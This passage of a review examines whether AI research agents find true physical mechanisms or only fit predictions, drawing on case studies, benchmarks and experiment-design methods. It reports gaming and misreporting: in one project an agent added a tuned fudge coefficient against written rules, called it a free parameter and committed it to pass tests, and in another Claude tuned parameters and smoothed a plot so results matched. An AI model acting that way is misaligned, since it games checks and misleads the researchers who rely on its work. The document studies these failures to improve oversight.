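Here μ runs from 0 across the line of sight to 1 along it, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and σᵥ² and σ²(BAO) describe the motions. At μ = 0 the formula gives σᵥ², and at μ = 1 it gives (1 + f)²σᵥ². If f is 0.7, the damping exponent is 2.9 times as large along the line of sight as across it. Fixed coefficients could not reproduce this variation with direction, so whenever the agent improved one multipole, another got worse.

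Nguyen first suggested in general terms that the architecture might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider it. The agent defended its design and went back to adjusting coefficients. When he told it that the damping depends on direction, it rebuilt the code in one session. The new version calculates the spectrum at a series of angles and combines the results numerically. The errors fell to about 2% or less, and four of the six multipoles passed the 1% test immediately. During its first sessions, the agent had already found two branches in the CLASS-PT code, one of which handled the damping correctly, but had chosen to copy the simpler one.

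Two multipoles were still off by 1% to 2%. The agent traced the problem to the term for the ripples,

e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_w

where k is larger for smaller length scales, P_w is the rippled part of the spectrum, and Σ² was a single number for all directions. It put a coefficient α in front of the second Σ²k² and tried values from 0 to 1. This can change the result considerably. Where Σ²k² is 0.5, the original formula keeps 91% of the ripple's height, and with α at 0.27 it keeps 69%. At that value all nine spectra came within 1% of CLASS-PT, every test passed, and the agent committed the change. The project's written rules had banned fudge factors from the start, but the agent described α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

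Nguyen exposed the problem by setting α to zero. The errors in the spectra that ignore direction rose above 1%, which he took as a sign that α was compensating for a defect elsewhere in the code. Removing a genuine physical term would also raise the errors, so this test is not decisive by itself. He got stronger evidence by asking the agent what α corresponded to in the theory. The agent confirmed that α appeared nowhere in CLASS-PT and that no derivation produced it.

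The correct solution took three lines of code. It used the direction-dependent Σ²(μ) in the ripple term as well and calculated that term separately at each angle. All nine spectra then passed with no tuned coefficient, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced α.

According to Nguyen, the agent had tuned the value of 0.27 to a single set of cosmological parameters, so it would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different ones. This is very likely, because the correct damping changes with f. He does not report how large the errors would have been.

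### What the two studies can support

Eulig's evidence comes from one simulated detector, and he coded all the episodes himself after the fact. Five episodes per prompt can show that a failure occurs but not how often, since three wrong mechanisms in five is compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 88%. The Gemini agents also ran in different software from the Claude agents, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the model. Eulig's two proposed checks flag all seven cases, but he designed them after seeing those cases.

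Nguyen describes a single project with one supervisor, who classified the problems himself and had the agent review his classification. The agent solved ten of the 15 documented problems alone and two with hints. The other three needed the supervisor's judgment. He stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record has no cases where his advice made things worse. Nguyen concludes that supervision mattered more than the model's ability, but he did not repeat the work with a stronger model or a different supervisor, so the project cannot separate their effects. He also acknowledges that he never tested whether pointing the agent to the right part of the CLASS-PT code, without mentioning any physics, would have worked as well.

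A calculation can also match CLASS-PT without matching the universe. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares CLASS-PT with an independent calculation. The two agreed better once the comparison used CLASS-PT's approximations for the damping and corrected three further subtleties in that program. An agent that has to reproduce CLASS-PT closely may therefore have to reproduce its approximations too.

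### Other projects, larger studies and newer models

Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, describes a similar experience with Claude Opus 4.5 in an essay on Anthropic's website. Using only text prompts, he supervised it through a calculation of the debris from particle collisions. The first draft took three days and looked professional, but Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match. For one plot, it left out a source of uncertainty that it considered too large and then smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was also wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system.

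Schwartz told Claude which part of the formula to derive again, and it did so correctly. He reports that the finished paper contains a new theorem and took two weeks instead of the usual year. He also had GPT and Gemini models check the calculations, which helped, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the particle study. Chauhan gave Claude Code agents data from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one world, drag grows with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. All five agents found laws that predicted new motion well enough to pass, but only one found the altered law. Another agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but reported ordinary proportional drag because that was simpler.

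A world with altered gravity gave the opposite result. Four of five agents found the new law, but only one predicted the orbits accurately enough to pass, perhaps because small errors build up over several orbits. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, so these results are preliminary.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields of science. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent obtained a result and then ignored it. Only 26% of the records showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. These figures make it more plausible that episode 19 was an example of something common, but they do not measure how often a correct answer had a wrong mechanism. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models they were studying,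 to label the records.

In the same study, the AI model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success that the statistical analysis could account for. The choice between two standard ways of giving the model tools and instructions explained only 1.5%. Neither set-up included a physicist who could supply the missing idea, so these results may not contradict Nguyen's view that supervision matters most, although they seem to.

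Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models than Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells. They ran each agent on the original data, on a version without the evidence for the right answer, and on a version whose evidence pointed to a different answer. An answer counted as grounded in the data if the agent got it right on the original data, changed it or raised a doubt when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it pointed to a different answer.

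By this standard, Opus 5.5's score fell from 98% to 35%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 100% to 33%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and named it anyway. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the questions, the share of Claude runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew.

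A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact, but most of the runs that kept the old answer did not mention a conflict. The questions also required a choice, so an agent could reach the right answer by ruling out the other options. The study is therefore good evidence that newer models can be right without using the data, and weaker evidence about wrong mechanisms. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a related problem in written science questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or searching through numbers.

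Other evidence is more favourable to the agents. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, describes agents that, given only a dataset and earlier papers, reproduced particle-physics measurements from start to finish, including some of the Higgs boson. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a report of work at the ATLAS experiment, states that as of August 2026 agents were worse than a competent human researcher at extracting physics from data, but that the gap was "not very wide".

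Reproducing a published measurement is closer to prompt C than to prompt A, because the earlier papers explain what to measure and often how. These successes therefore agree with Eulig's finding that agents can carry out a known analysis, but they don't show whether newer agents would do better with the open question. A reproduction also has a published answer that an agent could tune its analysis to match, as Nguyen's agent did with α. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) took precautions against this when an agent rebuilt a published collider analysis. It told the agent not to use the published numbers as targets, fixed the definitions and random seeds, and kept the agent's exploratory work separate from the evidence for the final result.

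## Whether AI systems recover physical laws or only predictions

An agent can't tune its analysis to a published answer if the examiner invents the physical system and keeps its equations private. The examiner writes a law into a simulator, lets the agent run experiments there, and gives the agent's formula two scores, one for how well it predicts new experiments and one for whether it matches the law in the code. Only the first score is available in a real laboratory, because nobody has the true law to compare with.

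The two scores can differ. Suppose the hidden force between two particles a distance r apart is e^(−r/2)/r, which fades quickly at long range. An agent that measures only between r = 1 and r = 2 might report a force of 0.61/r^1.72. This formula is within 5% of the truth over that range, so it would predict new experiments there well. But it has no exponential cut-off, and at r = 10 its value is 17 times too large. An agent can also find the right law and predict badly, for instance because of a bug in its code.

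### Searching for an equation

Symbolic regression, the method AI-Descartes used to generate its candidates, usually works by trial and selection. For the force above, the program might start with short random formulas such as a/r and a − br. It fits the constants a and b to the data and measures the remaining error. It keeps the best formulas, makes variants by changing an operation, adding a term or joining parts of two formulas, and repeats the process. The formula a/r^b might fit best at first, until a variant that multiplies a/r by e^(−br) reduces the error to the noise level. Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so the program penalises length. It can return only formulas built from operations the user allows.

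A language model can suggest the changes instead. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LLM-SR. The language model writes the skeleton of an equation as a short program, an optimiser fills in the constants, and an evolutionary search builds on the best results. A model trained on physics papers would probably try e^(−br)/r early, because physicists use similar formulas for screened forces. That speeds up the search, but a correct answer may then come more from the model's training than from the data.

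### Taking away the clues

Chen and colleagues measured how much background information helps an AI agent. They turned 97 physics problems into simulated environments, each with a hidden equation that links several inputs to one output. The agent can choose inputs and read the output up to 100 times, and can test one hypothesis along the way. It succeeds only if either a computer algebra program or a language model judges its equation equivalent to the hidden one, so a close fit is not enough.

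The researchers ran every problem at four levels of prior information.

| What the agent received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: description of the set-up, descriptions of the variables, and their usual names | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Level 2: no description of the set-up | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Level 3: no descriptions of the variables either | 36% | 32% | 22% |
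| Level 4: names replaced by var_1, var_2 and so on | 31% | 28% | 12% |

Gemini and o4-mini, which ran as reasoning models, succeeded less than half as often at the last level as at the first. Removing the description of the set-up lowered their success rates by 17 and 22 percentage points, respectively, while removing the names lowered them by only 5 and 4. Claude, which had a much smaller token limit, gained little from the descriptions, but removing the names eliminated nearly half of its remaining successes.

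With the full description, a good physicist could derive the equation on paper without doing any experiments, so success at level 1 reflects both memory and reasoning, and these drops do not measure recall alone. Level 4 is closer to discovery, and the two reasoning models still found about three in ten of the equations at that level. Their successful runs there used about 20 experiments on average, two to three times as many as at level 1. Neither model solved any problem with ten or more inputs except at level 1.

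Agents solved some problems when given less information that they had failed when given more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use background knowledge inconsistently. But the success rates reflect one attempt per problem, so some of these reversals could be luck.

### Worlds with altered physics

Even with anonymous variables, an agent can guess that the hidden equation comes from ordinary physics. To avoid this, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from those of ordinary physics. In one, the force between particles switches between attraction and repulsion over time. In another, everything accelerates in one direction as well as towards a central mass. Eleven of the worlds are public and the other 11 are private.

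An agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. It chooses where and how fast to release test particles and when to measure them, then receives their positions with about 5% random noise. In some worlds it can also set their charges or masses. It can use a program to fit the constants in a candidate law. At the end, it submits a Python function that predicts the motion and a short explanation in words. The agent is warned that the laws may differ from ours, but is not told how.

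To score the code, software fits the code's free constants (five at most) to the agent's own data, then runs the code on new particles. The score is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true positions. The pass mark of 0.1 is fairly lenient, because it allows a typical error of about a third (√0.1) of the spread in positions.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation out of 10 against a rubric that experts wrote, with 9 needed to pass. In a world with a screened force, a full score requires the exponential cut-off, a roughly correct screening length and the right role for each particle's properties. An ordinary power law scores 6 at most. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5 in this world and scored 3.

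A run passes only if it passes both tests. The table gives results for five of the 11 models, with the explanation marks rescaled to a 0–1 range. An agent that always guessed the average position would have a prediction error of about 1.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
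| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Four of the other models passed no worlds. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they chose than with random ones. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then tune its constants.

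### How often the scores disagreed

Wiemann and colleagues do not report how often the prediction and explanation tests disagreed overall, but their figures imply a minimum for GPT-5.5. It passed the prediction test in 35 of its 55 runs on the public worlds, and passed both tests in only about 24 of its 110 runs across all 22 worlds. If these figures come from the same runs, at least 11 of the 35 accurate runs (31%) failed the explanation test. The same calculation gives no minimum for Opus 4.7, which passed the prediction test in 25 runs on the public worlds and both tests in about 29 runs overall.

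The scores also disagreed in the other direction. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the law but failed the prediction test, because their code could not handle a particle heading straight for the centre. One program flung the particle far out of the system. An analysis of the failed predictions on the public worlds put 8 of GPT-5.5's 20 and 8 of Opus 4.7's 30 down to a right idea with wrong code. (Opus 4.7 did this analysis itself, so the split is approximate.)

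Some disagreements may come from the rubric. In a world governed by a "fractional Laplacian", a modified form of the operator in the usual equation for gravity, Qwen3.5 reported an inverse-square force with a coefficient of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for assuming an ordinary power law. In two dimensions, the half-power version of this operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a coefficient of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5 had therefore very probably found the right force law, and it lost marks for not naming the operator behind it.

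### The worlds that defeated every run

On four of the public worlds, neither leading model passed the prediction test in any run. One of these worlds contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones, all of which pull on the test particles. Neither model proposed invisible matter in any of the ten runs. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles pull harder to compensate, and GPT-5.5 added an overall pull towards the centre or gave the visible particles fixed orbits. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

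Another of these worlds has three hidden species of particle, with couplings of +1, +3 and −2, so one of them repels. All ten runs ended with a law that gave every particle the same coupling. In two of them, Opus 4.7 had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but discarded the result as overfitting. Preferring simpler laws usually helps in symbolic regression, but here it led the agent to reject a correct finding.

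Whether an agent found a law could also depend on luck in its early experiments. In the world where the force changes sign over time, one Opus 4.7 run measured the particles for long enough to see their velocities oscillate, and found the law. Another run with the same instructions tried shorter and shorter times, over which the force looks constant. After five of its 16 rounds, it submitted a 1/r force that didn't change over time.

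### A network that predicts orbits

The agents in these tests were told to find a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network learns one when it is trained only to predict. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems very well, with a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is.

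To find out what the network had learned, the researchers built an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. They made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of a planet's Newtonian state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared each copy's answers for unfamiliar orbits. If the network organised orbits by their Newtonian states, two planets in similar states should get similar answers across the tasks. Often they did not, and planets in very different states got similar answers.

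The next test was more direct. The researchers trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. As a control, the researchers used a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on that program's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the regression method was capable of finding it.

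One objection is that the control had information the network lacked. A light planet's orbit around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. Because the masses do not change, even one known force is enough to calculate the others using Newton's law. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but the implied force was still wrong, this time proportional to m₁/e^r.

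Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a blurred map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

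They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. When a network could see 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it could see only two, the reverse was true. The reason is clear from the approximate equation of motion over a short time step Δt:

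x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

To predict the next position from only the current and previous ones, a network has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton.

This is good evidence that transformers do not inevitably fail as Vafa and colleagues' network did. It is weaker evidence that they can discover Newtonian mechanics by themselves, because the researchers supplied an important part of it by limiting the network to two positions. The networks with longer memories, which fitted ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by predictive score would have picked one of them. Being able to read the force from a network's activity also does not show that the network would use the force in a new task, which is what the original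 probe tested.

Vafa and colleagues' method requires researchers to specify a theory to test for, so it can show that a network does not generalise according to Newton's laws, but not how it does generalise. A clue comes from their work on the board game Othello, where networks trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, yet the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

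### Systems that found laws, and what they started with

AI-Newton, which researchers at Peking University described in 2025, rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from noisy simulated data. It contains no language model, so it could not have copied these laws from a textbook. It looks for relations in one experiment at a time, then tries to extend them to other experiments by adding terms. It also defines its own concepts. For example, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a standard spring.

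The system's designers supplied experiments with objects such as balls, springs and slopes, measurements of position and time, and a formal language for building concepts. They did not supply the concepts of mass, energy or force. The result shows that software can build a theory from simple measurements, at least when its designers already know that such a theory exists and which experiments will reveal it.

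In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 language models in a simulated room called LongChang, with balls and boxes to push, throw or lift. Fourteen versions of the room each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. The agents receive readings of position and motion, a list of possible actions and a way to build equipment such as a pendulum. Agents based on language models usually receive an explicit task, but these agents get none, and they are not told to look for a law or that the physics may be unusual.

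GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%) in the altered rooms, and the other models made none. In one room, a steady force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object stops the force for ten units of time. Astra noticed the ball start to move by itself, postponed its planned collision test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

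A discovery counted only if GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the law was correct and that the recorded experiments supported every claim in the report. Claude Opus 5 found the correct law in 7 runs and Astra in 8, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged that 41 of Astra's 42 reports had enough support and that none of Opus 5's did. The judge comes from the same company as Astra, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a report. The near tie on correct laws is therefore probably a better guide to the difference between the two models than their discovery rates, 16.7% for Astra and zero for Opus 5.

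Most of Astra's reports were well supported but incomplete. In one room it established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% when it was told to find a law, warned that the physics might be altered and given a clue about each room. The rate fell to 4.8% in separate runs where it couldn't build equipment. With only about 42 runs in each condition, either change could be due to chance. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no useful difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40.

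The room with ordinary physics tested whether agents would find laws that were not there. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports for false or unsupported claims, but none of the rejected reports came from Astra or Opus 5. A DeepSeek model, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball went further on it after an equal push. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push.

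## Experiments that test the mechanism

An experiment tests a proposed mechanism when rival explanations predict a different result. For example, the agent that concluded that a grey tile had low friction could have pushed two balls equally hard from rest, one on the tile and one on the bare floor. If the tile has less friction, its ball should go further. If the original ball went further only because it was already moving, the two balls should stop at the same distance.

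### Separating two rivals

In 1965 the statisticians Hunter and Reiner turned this principle into a rule for choosing experiments. As *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes it, the experimenter fits both models to the data so far, then takes the next measurement where the squared difference between their predictions is largest. Dividing by the noise gives the criterion

D(x) = [ŷ₁(x) − ŷ₂(x)]² / σ²(x)

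where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two predictions under conditions x, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error there. The square root of D is the gap between the predictions in standard deviations.

Suppose an experiment to distinguish the two rate laws discussed earlier, r = 2c/(1 + c) and r = √c, measures each rate with an error of 5%. At c = 2 the predictions are 1.33 and 1.41, only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. At c = 10 they are 1.82 and 3.16. The gap is then 15 standard deviations if the first law is right and 8.5 if the second is, because the error grows with the rate. It would take more than 50 readings at c = 2 to separate the laws as well as one reading at c = 10.

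This comparison treats the constants in both laws as known. Usually they are not, and a rival law can be refitted to match a new reading. Suppose the measured rates at c = 1 and c = 10 are 1.00 and 3.16, exactly as the square-root law predicts. The other law, r = ac/(b + c), also fits both points if a = 4.16 and b = 3.16. The chemist needs to measure the rate at a third concentration, and the best choice depends on the measurement noise.

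| c | √c | Refitted rival | Gap | Gap in standard deviations, with 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 12 or more |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 0.32 | about 3 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |

If the error were the same size everywhere, c = 4 would be the better choice, but with a 5% error, c = 0.1 is much better. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) notes that Hunter and Reiner's original criterion assumes constant error. It also describes T-optimality, a later method that accounts for refitting in advance. This method holds one model fixed, fits the other to it as closely as possible, and chooses the conditions where the largest differences remain.

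A model's prediction can also be uncertain because the data do not determine its constants precisely. The criteria in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) therefore add this uncertainty to the measurement noise. Otherwise they would tend to favour conditions far from the existing data, where the models disagree only because neither prediction is precise.

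### Several rivals at once

With three or more rivals, an experiment may separate some pairs and not others. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, dealt with this by giving each model a probability and updating it after every experiment. They measured the remaining uncertainty by the entropy,

H = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

where πᵢ is the probability of model i. Two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of zero. The best next experiment is the one expected to reduce the entropy most. According to *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022), that expected reduction cannot be computed directly, so Box and Hill derived an upper bound for it. If the models' constants are known and all measurements have the same normally distributed error, the bound is proportional to

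D(x) = Σ πᵢπⱼ [ŷᵢ(x) − ŷⱼ(x)]² / σ²

with one term for each pair of models. A disagreement between two likely models therefore counts for more than the same disagreement with an unlikely one.

Suppose models 1 and 2 each have a probability of 48% and model 3 has 4%. In experiment A, models 1 and 2 predict the same result, and model 3's prediction differs by six standard deviations. In experiment B, models 1 and 3 predict the same result, and model 2's prediction differs by three. A has the larger gap between predictions, but it scores only 1.4, compared with 2.2 for B. The entropy over the three models starts at 1.20 bits. A perfectly clear result from A would remove only 0.24 bits on average, because model 3 is probably wrong already, whereas one from B would remove 1.00.

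The models' probabilities have to add up to 1, which can make a bad model look good. If a reading is five standard deviations from one model's prediction and eight from the other's, it favours the first by about 300 million to 1. Yet an error of five standard deviations would occur by chance less than once in a million readings, so both models are probably wrong. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for designing such experiments, credits Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti with an objection to these probabilities in 1983. It also describes an alternative in which each model has to fit the data adequately by itself, so the experiments may end with every model discarded. The researcher would then need to look for a mechanism that nobody has proposed yet.

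### Testing an agent's explanation in a new regime

These criteria require the rival explanations to be written as equations. An AI agent's report usually gives only one explanation, in words, and the reader may not know what the rivals are. Eulig proposes a simpler check for such cases, and one of his Gemini 2.5 Flash episodes can illustrate it.

1. *Extract the mechanism.* The agent argued that an electron's shower of particles spreads out the arrival times of the light, so the standard deviation σ should be larger for electrons than for muons at every distance.
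2. *Derive a signed prediction.* This is a statement about which of two quantities will be larger in a nearby regime that the agent did not use to justify its claim. The agent's argument worked at 10 metres, where σ was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. The prediction is that electrons will also have the larger σ at 20 metres.
3. *Obtain data in that regime.* The agent had already simulated 20 metres. Otherwise, one more run would have been enough.
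4. *Score the prediction.* At 20 metres σ was 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons. The prediction fails, so a person should review the explanation before anyone relies on it.

This check flagged four of Eulig's seven cases of a correct answer with a wrong mechanism. Running Nguyen's cosmology program with different cosmological parameters would have tested the coefficient of 0.27 in the same way.

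In the other three cases, the Claude agents used a relative time window and made no general claim that a test at a new distance could contradict. Eulig flagged these cases by recalculating a quantity already known to be sound, the fraction of photons in the first nanosecond. At 17 metres, for example, this fraction was 0.28 for muons and 0.14 for electrons, although the agents had said that electrons produce the sharper burst. This second check works when somebody already knows the right quantity to calculate, as in a replication or a benchmark, but not in a new field.

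Eulig designed both checks after coding these cases, so their perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones. Noise can also make the first check reject a sound claim. The correct explanation predicts a higher early fraction for muons, but at 25 metres, where few photons arrive, muons had the lower fraction in 11 of 26 runs. A single run at that distance would therefore be little better than chance as a test of the explanation. Requiring the prediction to fail by several standard errors would prevent most of these false alarms, though it might take more simulated events.

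Passing an experimental test does not confirm a mechanism, because a wrong mechanism may make the right prediction in every regime that anyone tries. The test still has an advantage over asking a second language model to review the argument, because it compares the mechanism's predictions with new data. The model's review covers only the reasoning, which may be coherent and wrong.

### Pushing a variable to its limit

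Eulig suggests using known limiting cases instead when no suitable nearby regime exists. In these limits, one effect is so strong or so weak that rival mechanisms often lead to simple and very different predictions.

Enzyme chemists use this to find out how an inhibitor works. A competitive inhibitor occupies the site where the enzyme's normal target, the substrate, would bind. A noncompetitive one binds elsewhere and slows the enzyme whether or not the substrate is in place. The rates are

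competitive: v = VS / [K(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S]

noncompetitive: v = VS / [(K + S)(1 + I/Kᵢ)]

where S and I are the concentrations of substrate and inhibitor, V is the enzyme's top speed, and K and Kᵢ are constants. Suppose I equals Kᵢ. With little substrate, S = K/10, the rates are 0.048V and 0.045V, which are hard to tell apart. With a large excess, S = 20K, they are 0.91V and 0.48V, because plentiful substrate crowds out a competitive inhibitor and does nothing to a noncompetitive one.

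*Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis* (2021) applies T-optimality to the same pair of laws. Its designs depend on which law the experimenter assumes to be true, so a chemist with no preference has to consider both. Extreme conditions can also introduce effects that neither law includes. For example, too much substrate slows some enzymes down, and a chemist who did not know this could mistake the slowdown for noncompetitive inhibition.

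### Changing the supposed cause

An intervention changes the supposed cause while keeping everything else as constant as possible. If the result does not change, that is evidence against the explanation.

Suppose a chemist claims that solid palladium particles speed up a reaction in a hot liquid. Some palladium may have dissolved, and the dissolved metal could be speeding up the reaction instead. Filtering out the particles halfway through would help settle this, but measuring the reaction more accurately would not. If the liquid keeps reacting at the same rate after filtering, the particles were not needed at that stage. If it stops, they probably were. The chemist has to filter while the liquid is hot, because dissolved palladium can settle back onto the particles as the liquid cools, and filtering would then remove both.

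Agents can intervene on simulated data too. The agents with the relative window could have discarded photons at random from each electron event until 14 remained, the typical number for a muon. The electrons' share should then have stayed well above the muons' 0.69 if the electrons' compact cascades caused the result, whereas most of the difference should have disappeared if the photon count caused it. Agents can run this test without knowing the right timing measure in advance.

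### Positive and negative controls

Negative controls leave out the supposed cause, and positive controls include something known to work. Both can be designed to test a mechanism, as the nitrogen-15 tests for ammonia were.

Drug screening offers another example. Suppose a docking program proposes a molecule that should fit into an enzyme's pocket, and the molecule does inhibit the enzyme. Many drug-like molecules also form tiny clumps in water, and the clumps inhibit enzymes by trapping them. A little detergent breaks up the clumps, so chemists can repeat the measurement with detergent added. The results might look like this:

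| Sample | Inhibition without detergent | Inhibition with detergent | What the sample checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent only | 0% | 0% | Neither the solvent nor the detergent affects the enzyme |
| Known pocket inhibitor | 85% | 84% | The assay can still detect a real inhibitor in detergent |
| Known clumping molecule | 80% | 4% | This amount of detergent does break up clumps |
| New molecule | 80% | 78% | The claim itself |

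The known clumping molecule lost its effect in the third row, which shows that the detergent was strong enough for the test. The new molecule kept its effect in the last row. Taken together, the four rows make clumping an unlikely explanation for the new molecule's effect. The molecule might still bind somewhere other than the predicted pocket. A further experiment could check this, for example by testing whether it competes with a molecule known to bind in that pocket.

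### A second instrument that fails differently

Repeating a measurement on a similar instrument can reveal a broken detector but not a weakness in the method. An alloy of equal parts iron and cobalt shows the difference. In its ordered form, iron sits at the corners of each cube and cobalt at the centre. As with the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, ordering produces an extra diffraction peak, whose strength depends on the square of the difference between the two atoms' scattering. Iron has 26 electrons and cobalt 27, so for X-rays the extra peak is roughly

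(27 − 26)² / (27 + 26)² ≈ 0.04%

as strong as the main ones, before corrections for angle. An ordinary X-ray diffractometer will probably miss it, and so will a second one from another manufacturer.

Neutrons scatter from nuclei instead of electrons, and iron nuclei scatter them nearly four times as strongly as cobalt nuclei. The corresponding ratio is about 34%, which is large enough to detect easily. Clifford Shull and Sidney Siegel used neutrons to study ordering in such alloys in 1949.

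The two methods can still share a bad sample. If the powder is not typical of the batch, both will describe the powder correctly, but their results will not apply to the batch as a whole.

### Systems that choose experiments to separate hypotheses

Most automated laboratories do not choose experiments in this way. King lists their typical aims as searching efficiently, optimising a result or learning a predictive model. These aims can lead a laboratory away from experiments that would distinguish between rival mechanisms. For example, a laboratory optimising for a rate of 1 would settle at c = 1, where the two rate laws agree in value and slope.

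*AutoSciLab* (Desai, Addamane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chose experiments to improve a result rather than to test an explanation. One task was to steer light from a patterned surface. The system chose each pattern for its expected improvement over the best so far, and found patterns that sent three to four times as much of the light in the chosen direction as its training examples did. It then fitted a six-term equation to what it had learned, but the method has no step for finding a pattern that would distinguish this equation from a rival. The study also compared the equation with a neural network instead of the real surface, so the equation may partly describe the network.

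*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does look for such experiments. A small language model suggests many possible mechanisms, and a larger one condenses them into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a region worth exploring. Software picks the experiment in that region where the candidates' predictions differ most, then refits the candidates to the enlarged data and to random resamples of it. The system keeps choosing experiments that separate the candidates until the best one stops changing, then chooses experiments that improve the estimates of that candidate's constants.

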